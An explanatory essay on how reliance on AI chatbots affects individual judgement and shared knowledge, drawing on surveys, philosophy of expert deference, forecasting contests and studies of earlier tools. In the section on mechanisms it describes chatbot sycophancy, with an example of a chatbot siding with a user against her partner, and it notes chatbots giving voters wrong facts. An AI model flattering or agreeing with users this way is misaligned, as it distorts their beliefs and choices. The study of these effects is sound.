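# Epistemic Dependence on AI Systems and Its Effects on Society

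## What people hand over to AI, and two kinds of harm that could follow

Epistemic dependence means relying on another person or system for beliefs or judgements that one cannot or does not check. It long predates AI, and most of what anyone knows about medicine, law or distant countries rests on it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have also come to depend in this way on AI systems, especially chatbots. These run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and then write their own answers. Researchers in several fields now study how this dependence affects the people who rely on AI and the knowledge a society shares.

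A voter with a long ballot might ask a chatbot when registration closes and confirm the date on the county's website. She then asks what a water bond would cost her household, checks the answer against the local paper, and finds that it is right too. By the next election she has stopped checking, and she also asks the chatbot whom to support for the school board. None of this is foolish, since checking took time and had never found an error.

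The voter is invented, but her habits are plausible. Shortly before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on a year of ChatGPT conversations, up to June 2026, from an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States. In conversations about politics, users asked for evidence only 0.22% of the time and cited a source of their own just 0.36% of the time. These figures surely understate how often people check, though nobody knows by how much, because chat logs don't show whether a user also looked at a county website in another tab.

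### Memory, reasoning and judgement

The voter handed over three kinds of mental work. Recalling the registration date takes memory. Working out what the water bond would cost her takes reasoning, from the size of the bond to her own bill. Choosing a school board member takes judgement, because she has to decide how much she cares about class sizes compared with taxes. Mistakes get harder for her to catch from the first task to the third. She can look up the date, and she can follow the arithmetic if she has the patience. But she has no correct answer to check the choice of candidate against, and any recommendation already contains somebody's weighting of schools against taxes, whether or not she notices it.

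Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people use an outside aid for mental work they would otherwise do in their heads. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) gives the example of saving passwords on a computer. Most offloading of this kind is harmless, but one known drawback is the "Google effect", in which people avoid remembering what they expect to find again with a search engine.

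Belief offloading goes further, because a person lets an AI system form or sustain her beliefs, not just supply information for them. In an example from Guingrich and colleagues, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. She keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see herself as a Waitrose sort of person, although on her own values she would have picked the cheaper ALDI. Someone who instead asks about price and quality, learns that Waitrose is nearer but more expensive, and chooses ALDI has offloaded the search but still made the decision herself.

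Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions for belief offloading: the person holds a belief because of what the AI put forward (uptake), reasons or acts from it (formation), and continues to be guided by it after the conversation ends (integration). Their formal definition requires integration, but they later allow that a case may qualify on uptake and formation alone. Whether integration is required matters for measurement, because a one-hour experiment can observe uptake and action but not a belief that lasts for months.

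Researchers use the word "delegation" for nearly opposite things. For Guingrich and colleagues, it means "research this; I'll decide", with the person keeping the final say. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use it to mean taking an AI's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison of alternatives or little thought. This is close to what other researchers call cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or deliberation. A doctor surrenders in this sense if she reads "benign" on the screen and signs the report before forming a view of the scan. Surrender describes how she accepted the answer, which need not leave her with a lasting belief.

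Overreliance means following an AI more often than its accuracy warrants, so whether someone overrelies depends on both the AI's accuracy and their own. Suppose the doctor reads scans correctly nine times in ten and her AI tool is right eight times in ten. If she defers to the tool whenever they disagree, she overrelies on it, and her patients would do better without it. If the tool were right nineteen times in twenty, the same habit would be sensible, at least for today's patients, though she would depend on the tool just as much. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people accepted AI suggestions even when these were wrong, and needed deliberate friction, such as prompts to reflect, before they judged the suggestions critically again.

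### A wrong belief, a lost skill and a loss to everyone else

Public argument about AI and thinking tends to run together outcomes that have different causes and would need different remedies.

A wrong belief does immediate harm, as when a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline and she cannot vote. A conversational manner can make people more likely to believe such errors. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a more conversational chatbot earned more trust, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Of the two kinds of harm, this is the one that better technology could largely remove, because a chatbot that always gave the right deadline would not misinform anyone about it, however conversational it was.

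Deskilling is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work. A student who has a chatbot plan every essay may find in an exam that she cannot plan one herself. The test for deskilling is unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task without the AI. Making the tool more accurate does not prevent deskilling and could make it worse, because people who use a tool that never fails have no reason to stay in practice. The doctor with the excellent tool was right nine times in ten on her own, but after five years of agreeing with it, she may be right less often without it.

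*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against two habits, delegating so often that one no longer practises the skill and ceasing to do the reasoning needed to assess the output. It cites a study in which frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, with cognitive offloading as the statistical mediator. This correlation cannot show that AI caused the difference, since people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) identifies the same limitation in most of the existing evidence and reports randomised trials meant to address it.

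Losing some skills does little harm. Few people, for example, need to know their friends' phone numbers by heart. The loss is worrying when people need the skill to catch the AI's mistakes. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) conjectures that curiosity is also at risk, because an AI agent that solves problems before its user has put them into words could weaken the user's habit of noticing gaps in their own knowledge. The paper also describes how such agents can benefit individuals by narrowing the gap in knowledge between them and better-informed parties.

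The remaining loss falls on other people. Shared knowledge is the public stock that people add to and draw on, such as textbooks, research and question-and-answer sites. A programmer who met an obscure error used to ask about it on a public forum, where the reply stayed for the next person. Now she asks a chatbot in private and fixes the error. She has no false belief, and her skills may be no weaker, but the forum doesn't get an answer that others could use. Economists have modelled an extreme version, called knowledge collapse, in which people stop adding to shared knowledge and it dwindles. This would also harm people who have never used a chatbot.

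### Harm with an event and harm without one

Direct security harm is damage that can be traced to an event, either an attack that uses or targets AI or an intrusion by an AI system itself. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, breaks in and locks the patient records. The hospital knows which day it happened. Investigators can work out how the intruder got in, engineers can fix the flaw, and the police have someone to look for.

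The voter, by contrast, stopped judging candidates for herself gradually, and nobody attacked her. The harm, if there is one, builds up through choices that each look sensible. Health advice works in much the same way. Salud America's *Chatbot Diagnosis* lists speed, little or no cost and help with understanding lab results among the reasons Americans give for taking medical questions to a chatbot. These reasons come from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. Pew Research Center's report on that survey, *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026), found that nearly all who use chatbots for health consider the information helpful, so it would be hard to tell any one of them to stop.

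*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) argues that existing risk frameworks cannot capture slow damage of this sort, such as a gradual convergence of beliefs across a population. That may be true, but a harm with no identifiable event is also easy to allege and hard to disprove. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* concedes that there is little empirical evidence on how such a "boiling frog" scenario would play out, and those who warn of one should be the ones to provide that evidence.

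### How many people use AI assistants, and for what

By November 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes an interview OpenAI's Adam Fry gave to the newsletter Big Technology. Fry also said ChatGPT's search-like queries were about a fifth of Google's volume. The actual number of people is probably somewhat lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI's own study accepts that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

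*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that 49% used chatbots and 24% used them daily. The 2024 figure for chatbot use was 33%, though the question was slightly different. The most common purpose was searching for information, at 42% of all adults, while 20% sought medical advice, 13% news and 10% emotional support. Sixty per cent read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so a fair number of people get AI answers without using a chatbot.

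In one survey, 28% of adults said chatbots make them better informed, and 5% said chatbots make them less informed. About half the sample does not use chatbots, so among users, well over half reported a benefit and about one in ten reported a harm. These answers are weak evidence of either effect, because people with false beliefs do not know to report them.

People ask ChatGPT for guidance more often than for finished text, according to OpenAI's own records. In October 2026 the company published statistics on a million consumer messages a month, sorted by topic with an automated classifier. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examined the files and found that practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness) made up 28.1% of requests in September 2026 and had been the largest category every month since March 2025. Requests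 for information made up about another fifth (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Only 32.2% of requests were related to work, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026), but the statistics understate business use because they exclude company accounts.

People often use AI for decisions at work too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) divided work requests into 165 activities. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the largest in the United States was making decisions and solving problems, with 21.6% of work requests in the first quarter of 2026. Requests for advice had grown from 5.5% to 9.0% over the preceding year. The decision-making and problem-solving category is broad and could include both an engineer tracing a fault and a manager choosing whom to dismiss.

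All these figures count questions, not whether the person compared the answer with anything else or acted on it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that most studies measure willingness, adoption or self-reported use, and that the evidence is too limited to tell how common delegation in their strong sense is.

### Three mechanisms

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful account of how such use could do damage on a large scale. It defines epistemic risks as risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its information environment healthy, and it names three mechanisms.

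Persuasion and manipulation may be deliberate, as when a campaign or a fraudster uses a model to influence people's opinions. They may also be accidental, through sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. Guingrich and colleagues describe someone who wants help wording a complaint to a romantic partner. The chatbot supplies the wording but also agrees that the partner is immature, and the user then starts a fight. Researchers who study chat records rate conversations for disempowerment potential, meaning how far a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The conversation about the partner would rate higher than one that stopped at the wording. Deliberate persuasion also blurs the contrast with security harms, since a manipulation campaign has a culprit and a start date even if its effects on belief are slow.

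The second mechanism is cognitive offloading, which Yang and colleagues argue AI enables in a qualitatively different way from earlier technologies. The main argument for this is that AI can take over a wider range of mental tasks. A calculator does only arithmetic, whereas a chatbot can also summarise, plan, evaluate and write. Whether this wider range makes AI different in kind is open to dispute.

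Feedback loops arise because models learn from what people write, people absorb what models write, and later models learn from those people. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish this from model collapse, a technical fault in which models trained on other models' output lose information about the original human data. Engineers can guard against model collapse by keeping old data and filtering out machine text, but filtering doesn't help if people themselves have changed how they think and talk. Controlled studies have found that AI can improve one person's stories or ideas while making a group's more alike. The full loop, in which that sameness feeds the next model, has not been studied. Using a variety of models or ways of prompting them could weaken it.

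Yang and colleagues expect the mechanisms to amplify one another. Someone who has stopped checking, for example, is easier to persuade. They also think AI could be an unprecedented means of improving how people come to know things, but not "by default". That is a forecast about incentives, which no one has measured. Much depends on what AI advice replaces. A chatbot may be a step down for a voter who used to read two newspapers closely, but it could easily be a step up for one who used to go by yard signs.

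## When it is reasonable to take an AI's word

A voter who takes a chatbot's word for what a water bond would cost her holds a belief without having the evidence for it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists some of his own beliefs of this kind, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that a stalling car needs its carburettor rebuilt. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all, because there is too much of it for one lifetime.

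Suppose Ann has investigated a question and has evidence for her answer, while Bob has not. Bob may still have good reasons to believe that Ann has good reasons for her answer. His reasons concern Ann (her training, the work she has put in) and add nothing to the case for the answer itself. Hardwig counts Bob's belief in the answer as rational, even if Bob could never follow Ann's evidence. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more, which seems backwards.

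On this account, thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. Someone who always did so would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". A patient should not diagnose herself, even after reading up a little. She can check on her doctor, but mostly by asking other doctors, so she is still relying on experts. She may reasonably refuse to defer if she thinks her doctor is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more for her than for another doctor, who can test the arguments directly.

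Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years preparing the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then went through more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper came about. So either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community as a whole knows it.

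### Whether the argument carries over to AI

According to Hardwig, a chain of people taking each other's word has to end with somebody who has the evidence. When a chatbot relays a published study's findings, the chain still ends with the researchers, but it may end with the AI itself if the AI is reading a scan or forecasting an election. The user can then have good reason to believe that the AI is usually right, but not that anyone understands why it is right in this case.

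Reliabilist philosophers hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, whether or not anyone understands the process. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* applies this view to AI systems, which need not understand the truth as long as they reliably track it. On this view, whether to trust a system depends on its demonstrated competence and on whether people can test what it tells them.

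There is also a dispute about whether AI output is testimony, since on most accounts a testifier must intend to communicate something, and current AIs probably have no intentions. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests treating an AI as if it were a human testifier wherever the resemblance is relevant, without redefining testimony to include AI output. This seems sensible, since we don't need a thermometer to have intentions before we believe it. The layperson's grounds for refusing to take someone's word also apply to AI, in altered form. A chatbot has no colleagues to cover for, but its developer has commercial interests, and it may tend to agree with whoever is asking.

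### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the term "artificial epistemic authority" for an AI that is substantially better placed than its user to find the truth in some domain. There are two main views of how the user should treat its answers. Preemptionism, which Linda Zagzebski and others have defended for human authorities, is the view that the authority's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. The total-evidence view is that the user should add the verdict to those reasons, usually giving it a lot of weight.

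The case for preemptionism rests on track records. If an adviser is right more often than you are, any compromise between its judgement and yours will be less accurate than its judgement alone. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time on a set of yes-or-no questions, an AI is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, both are right on 665 and both wrong on 15. They disagree on the remaining 320, where the AI is right 285 times and the user 35 times.

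| What the user does when they disagree | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 700 |
| Tosses a coin | 825 |
| Always defers | 950 |
| Defers except where the AI is wrong | 985 |

Someone who defers gets 250 more questions right than someone who relies on their own judgment. This gap is the difference between 95% and 70% accuracy, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that mistakes are unrelated.

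A user who weighs all her evidence correctly will usually reach the same verdict as a preemptionist, but with different confidence. Suppose she and the AI disagree. The AI's record gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of its answer, and her own record gives odds of 7 to 3 against it. Multiplying the two (19 × 3/7) gives about 8 to 1 in favour, so she should side with the AI and be 89% confident. When they agree, she can be almost 98% confident. A preemptionist would be 95% confident in both cases, and so would miss a useful warning when they disagree. A doctor, for example, might well order another test at 89% but not at 95%.

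Weighing the evidence changes the user's conclusion only when she knows something unusual about the case. Suppose she has read the terms of the water bond, and she is right 99 times in 100 when she has done so. Her odds of 99 to 1 outweigh the AI's 19 to 1, so she should keep her own answer.

But she has to know which cases these are. In the table, overriding the AI selectively can get her at most 35 more questions right, and to get them she must pick out the one disagreement in nine where she is right. If fewer than half of her overrides are correct, she would do better to defer every time. Experiments in which people follow an AI's wrong answers give little reason to assume that they can pick out the right cases.

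### When the average misleads

The 95% figure is an average, and accuracy could vary widely between topics. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time on 900 of the questions and 59% on the other 100, while the user is right 70% of the time on both. If she knew which topics the AI was weak on, she could answer those questions herself and get 961 right overall. Without knowing that, she would still get 950 right by deferring to the AI on every question.

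That small overall loss comes entirely from the weak topics, where her own answer is right in 62% of disagreements and she gives it up every time. Her questions may also differ from those used to measure the 95%. If four-fifths of them fall on weak topics, the AI will be right only 67% of the time, and she would do better to ignore it altogether.

The voter faces this risk because she is extending the chatbot's record from one kind of question to another. She can learn very little from her checks on the registration date and the water bond about how good the chatbot is on a school board race in a small county, which hardly anyone has written about. Its answers may read just as fluently on both kinds of question.

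Lange prefers a version of the total-evidence view meant to handle such cases. Under this version, the user defers by default but withholds or revisits her deference when the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or she has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. Read literally, this is close to preemptionism with exceptions, because a user who finds none of these conditions simply defers.

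Lange also expects this rule to protect human expertise, since experts must stay engaged to spot the exceptions. This empirical claim is doubtful where exceptions are rare. A radiologist who finds one exception a month gets practice in monitoring a tool, not in reading scans. Few current systems meet Lange's standard for deference. Narrow medical imaging tools come closest, provided they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and give doctors a way to question odd results.

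### Opacity and accountability

Human experts often hesitate or contradict themselves when they are out of their depth, and a listener can ask how they reached their conclusion. Lange argues that AI systems lack these signs, and that a system's good record may lead users to assume it has already considered their reasons. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict is then left with no reasons. Lange overstates the point about hesitation, since forecasting systems give probabilities and chatbots can hedge, though a hedge only helps if it appears on the answers that are wrong.

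*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) raises a different objection, which would apply even to a very reliable system. Philosophers commonly distinguish trusting a person, who can betray us, from relying on an object such as a rope, which can only fail. Scientists cannot check most of their colleagues' work, so they have to trust them in this moral sense, with peer review and training to keep that trust justified. They can extend the same trust to an instrument they don't understand, because someone else understands it and is accountable for it.

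Many AI systems break this arrangement because their computation is too fast and complex for any human to follow, even the developers. No one can therefore take full, informed responsibility for the result. Koskinen illustrates the problem with an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, garish patch that anyone could print and place in a scene. With the patch in view, image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in it. It is still not entirely clear why the patch works.

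Juan Durán and Nico Formanek reply that scientists can justifiably rely on an opaque process if they have tested it thoroughly, tried to break it and kept a record of its successes and failures. John Zerilli and colleagues point out that human decision-makers are opaque too, and that people demand more transparency from machines than from each other. Koskinen answers that science doesn't accept "it came to me" as a justification from humans either. Scientists have to give public reasons that others can examine, and an opaque classifier may not provide any.

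This answer is convincing, but it applies to fewer cases than it may appear to. Koskinen agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that opacity does no harm when an AI only suggests a hypothesis and people establish it by other means. If an AI proposes a drug and a clinical trial shows that the drug works, no one needs to know where the idea came from. The objection applies when the AI's output is itself the evidence, such as when a classifier sorts images that no one will look at again.

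Outside science, accountability also seems easier to arrange than the argument implies. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and manufacturers were still accountable for what they sold. A hospital could likewise accept liability for a diagnostic tool it can't explain. An injured patient could then sue the hospital, but its liability wouldn't help a doctor tell which diagnoses are wrong.

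### The extended-mind reply

The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that tools can become parts of a person's mind. People do not monitor their own memory or understand how it works, he argues, so there is no reason to demand that they monitor a tool that has become part of their thinking. Koskinen considers whether this more radical argument could apply to AI. If a chatbot could become part of its user in this way, her dependence on it would be no more troubling than her dependence on her own memory.

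For a tool to count as part of someone's mind, Clark requires that the user accept what it delivers more or less automatically, without much scrutiny. So the closer a chatbot comes to meeting this requirement, the closer its user comes to cognitive surrender. Clark does expect people to take care when they first adopt a tool, but it's hard to see how anyone could do so properly with a system whose workings nobody can inspect. Unlike a person's memory, a chatbot can also change overnight when a company releases a new version.

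Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard set a stricter condition, that the person must be in a position to respond if something goes wrong. A scientist would meet this condition if her classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but Koskinen observes that she would not if it made an equally serious mistake that was harder to see.

### Changing one's mind

Deferring to an AI is easier to defend when people can later change their minds. Coeckelbergh (2025) argues in *AI and Epistemic Agency* that AI can make this harder. In one example, Claire grew up among racists, has learned that what they taught her has no scientific basis, and wants to stop believing it. But propagandists can use AI to target her with racist material, and her feed algorithms may show her mainly people who share her old views. An AI may also present her with a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, which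 she could mistake for causation.

Claire remains free to change her mind in all of these cases, but revising her belief now takes a good deal of work, while keeping it takes none. This is a persuasive description of a possible harm, but a thought experiment cannot show how often it happens, or even whether AI makes revising beliefs harder or easier on balance. Coeckelbergh is mainly concerned with social media and search. A chatbot could also make revision easier, since Claire could ask it in private for the evidence against what her family believes.

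### How good AI judgement is now

Forecasting contests are an unusually clean test of judgement because nobody can look up the answers in advance. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran one in spring 2026 with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus then compared the professionals' pooled forecasts with those of the ten bots that did best on the other questions.

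The professionals beat the bots by 1.25 points per question in the spring, a margin too small to distinguish from chance, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of just 0.26 points in the next round. Individual professionals have held up somewhat better. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer.

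AI systems have also done well in other forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup as of late August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had thought a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

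Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market overreacts. In one case it describes, the company's own forecasters barely changed theirs, because the Federal Reserve had given no signal, and they were right. This is a fair point about one weakness. But the company also cites Metaculus's statement that professionals had led every contest "by a large margin", which is out of date after the spring and summer results.

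It is therefore reasonable for people who aren't professional forecasters to defer to the best bots on questions like these, but they need some idea of which bots those are. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots in the summer contest, they lost to the professionals by 12 points per question. The leading bots are mostly specialised systems, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. It's also unclear how far the best bots' success extends to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would affect the chances of a stock market crash.

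Another advantage of forecasts is that people can eventually check them against what happened, which isn't possible for most questions. A forecasting contest can show that a bot has got worse even if no human could have spotted the error in its reasoning. Nobody publishes scores for a chatbot's advice on personal decisions, such as whether to confront a sister or change careers.

### What is lost when the AI is right

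Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that even when an AI is right and the user has good grounds for believing so, the user still lacks a grasp of the reasons for the answer. The more reliable the answers are, the less incentive the user has to work the reasons out. If enough people choose not to, Hila expects society to produce less knowledge that somebody understands, and people to become worse at their duties as professionals and citizens.

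Accuracy often matters more than understanding. A patient who must choose between an unexplained diagnosis that is 95% likely to be right and a well-explained one that is 70% likely to be right should take the first, assuming that both figures hold for cases like hers, because an explanation is of little use if the diagnosis is wrong. Societies come to know more than any of their members by dividing up mental labour, so she doesn't need to understand medicine herself, any more than each of the 99 physicists needed to understand the whole experiment.

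But the division of labour works because somebody understands each part. If patients defer to radiologists and radiologists defer to a machine, there may be nobody left who could explain the diagnosis, or notice that a new scanner has made the machine less accurate. Hila describes language models as passing on information that people have already established, in which case somebody would still understand it. That is no longer always true, because models now solve important open problems in mathematics, as de Neufville notes. Leading mathematicians have complained that solutions were only ever a proxy for understanding.

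When a question is partly about values, relying on an AI's answer may bring no gain in accuracy to make up for the loss of understanding. Suppose a voter follows a chatbot's recommendation and votes for the school board candidate she would have chosen herself after a week of reading. She can't explain her choice to her neighbour, and if the candidate later abandons the policy that would have won her over, she has no reason to notice.

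## What earlier tools did to memory and skill

In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who brings his inventions to King Thamus. Theuth promises that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that writing will weaken memory, because people who trust in it will stop practising theirs. He calls it "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding". He also expects people to read so much without instruction that they seem to know things they don't.

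Anyone who worries about AI's effect on thinking is likely to hear about Thamus, the king in Plato's *Phaedrus* who warned that writing would weaken memory. Critics of chatbots now predict much the same, and Thamus seems to have been wrong about what mattered. People with books may well memorise less, but writing let them keep and correct far more than anyone could remember, and we know of his warning only because Plato wrote it down. Later critics made similar complaints about calculators and search engines. They could easily see what people stood to lose, because people already had it, but nobody at Thamus's court could have pictured a library. If such warnings have kept failing for more than two thousand years, those who think AI is different should have to show why.

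This is a good reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't justify assuming no harm. Nobody tested people's memories before and after they learned to write, so we don't know how much they lost. People also enjoy repeating old warnings that now look silly, and may forget the ones that came true. Researchers have at least taken measurements for four later tools.

### Calculators

Calculators are the optimists' best example. Barton notes that Marilyn Suydam had located 75 studies of calculators in classrooms from the late 1960s and the 1970s. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of schoolchildren with and without calculators. The calculator users generally did better on basic skills, even with pencil and paper, and they liked mathematics more. The exception was grade 4, when children are nine or ten, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils.

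Ellington combined 53 studies in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000) and 54 in a similar analysis published in 2003. Pupils did better when both their lessons and their tests included calculators. Results were mixed on tests without calculators, which are more informative because they measure unaided performance, but calculator use did not hinder pupils' skills.

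However, most of these children were still learning arithmetic by hand. The studies are good evidence that a calculator does little harm alongside ordinary teaching, but we can't infer from them what would happen to a child who got a calculator instead.

### The Google effect

People came to rely on search engines for facts they would once have memorized. In 2011 the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science* on what became known as the Google effect. In one, participants typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements later recalled fewer of them than those who believed it would erase them. Participants also remembered where to find a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

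The first of the four experiments tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, then pressed a key to indicate the colour of each word they saw. They were slower on computer words such as "Google" after hard questions, supposedly because the word's meaning distracted them from its colour.

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, tried to repeat this experiment because their rules called for testing the first significant result in each paper. They found no significant effect in their first 104 participants, or after adding another 130. Sparrow objected that they had changed the design, for example by having participants memorise one number for a whole block of words, when the original participants had to memorise a new six-digit number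 before every word. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, addressed these objections and tested 117 people in Germany. In the main analysis of 89 of them, the data were five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Hesselmann also noticed that the original paper's main result relied on four words, and that it was unclear whether 46 or 69 people had taken part.

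Both replications tested only whether hard questions bring the internet to mind. Neither repeated the memory experiments, so they don't show that the Google effect on memory has failed to replicate.

Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and reported a moderate overall effect. Their average is hard to interpret because it combines memory tests with brain measurements and people's ratings of their confidence in their own memory. Individual effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, and the upper figure is so large that it probably reflects a problem with the original study or with how Gong and Yang coded it.

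Even if the memory result is solid, the effect isn't necessarily harmful. The magazine The Psychologist pointed out that the 2011 study did not involve the internet, and that people might have forgotten just as much if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend. Someone who doesn't memorise a fact because she can look it up has not lost the ability to memorise. She will be worse off only if she needs the fact when she can't look it up, or if remembering it would have helped her notice that something else was false.

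### Satellite navigation

Researchers have tried to find out whether people's navigation skills decline when they use satellite navigation. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. In one maze, the drivers learned which paths led to hidden objects and then had to choose between new pairs of paths. The new choices were easier for drivers who had learned where the objects lay relative to the landmarks than for those who had learned a rule such as "go left when I see the pyramids".

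Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on several measures. The correlations were between −0.20 and −0.26, so GPS use accounted for roughly 4% to 7% of the variation in their scores. Thirteen of the drivers returned three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some of the tests.

Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS use caused the decline. They argue that poor navigation skills hadn't led heavy users to GPS, because these users rated their own sense of direction no lower than lighter users did. But the drivers' self-ratings were a poor guide to how well they did in the mazes, and on one test those who rated themselves higher did worse. So the ratings can't rule out that weaker navigators use GPS more.

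A much larger study, *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), found no link. Its 817 participants answered almost the same questionnaire about GPS reliance, then played a mobile game in which they studied a map and steered a boat to a series of targets from memory. People who relied more on GPS took routes about as efficient as everyone else's, and the sample was large enough to detect even a small difference.

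Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) pooled 18 studies in *GPS use and navigation ability* and found weak negative correlations between GPS use and both knowledge of one's surroundings (−0.18) and self-rated sense of direction (−0.25). They found no significant link between GPS use and the ability to find one's way. They judged 69% of the studies they reviewed to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

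In their breakdown of the results on knowledge of surroundings, all five studies that asked people how much they used GPS found that heavier users knew less. But among six experiments in which people used GPS, two found that it helped, two that it hurt, and two that it made no difference. One would expect this pattern if poor navigators simply use GPS more, or if GPS does harm that takes years to build up, which a short experiment would miss.

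### Cockpit automation

The evidence of lost skill is stronger in aviation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with and without various automated systems. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All of them had trained to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two still practised it without help from the automation. Even so, the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well.

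They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the flight computer, a pilot has to keep track of where the plane is and work out from a chart what to do next. All 16 had learned to navigate this way using radio beacons, but none still practised it. Only one completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven were wrong by at least two nautical miles about where to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude.

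The researchers also disabled the warning system without telling the pilots and gave them false airspeed readings. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times.

During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing, though attentive pilots may simply be better pilots.

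The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't show how much of the trouble was due to automation. False airspeed readings would be hard for any pilot. But a 1971 experiment makes skill loss a plausible explanation. After training, pilots stopped flying for four months. Their control skills held up, but their memory for procedures got significantly worse. US rules reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but can't fly on instruments after six months without flying.

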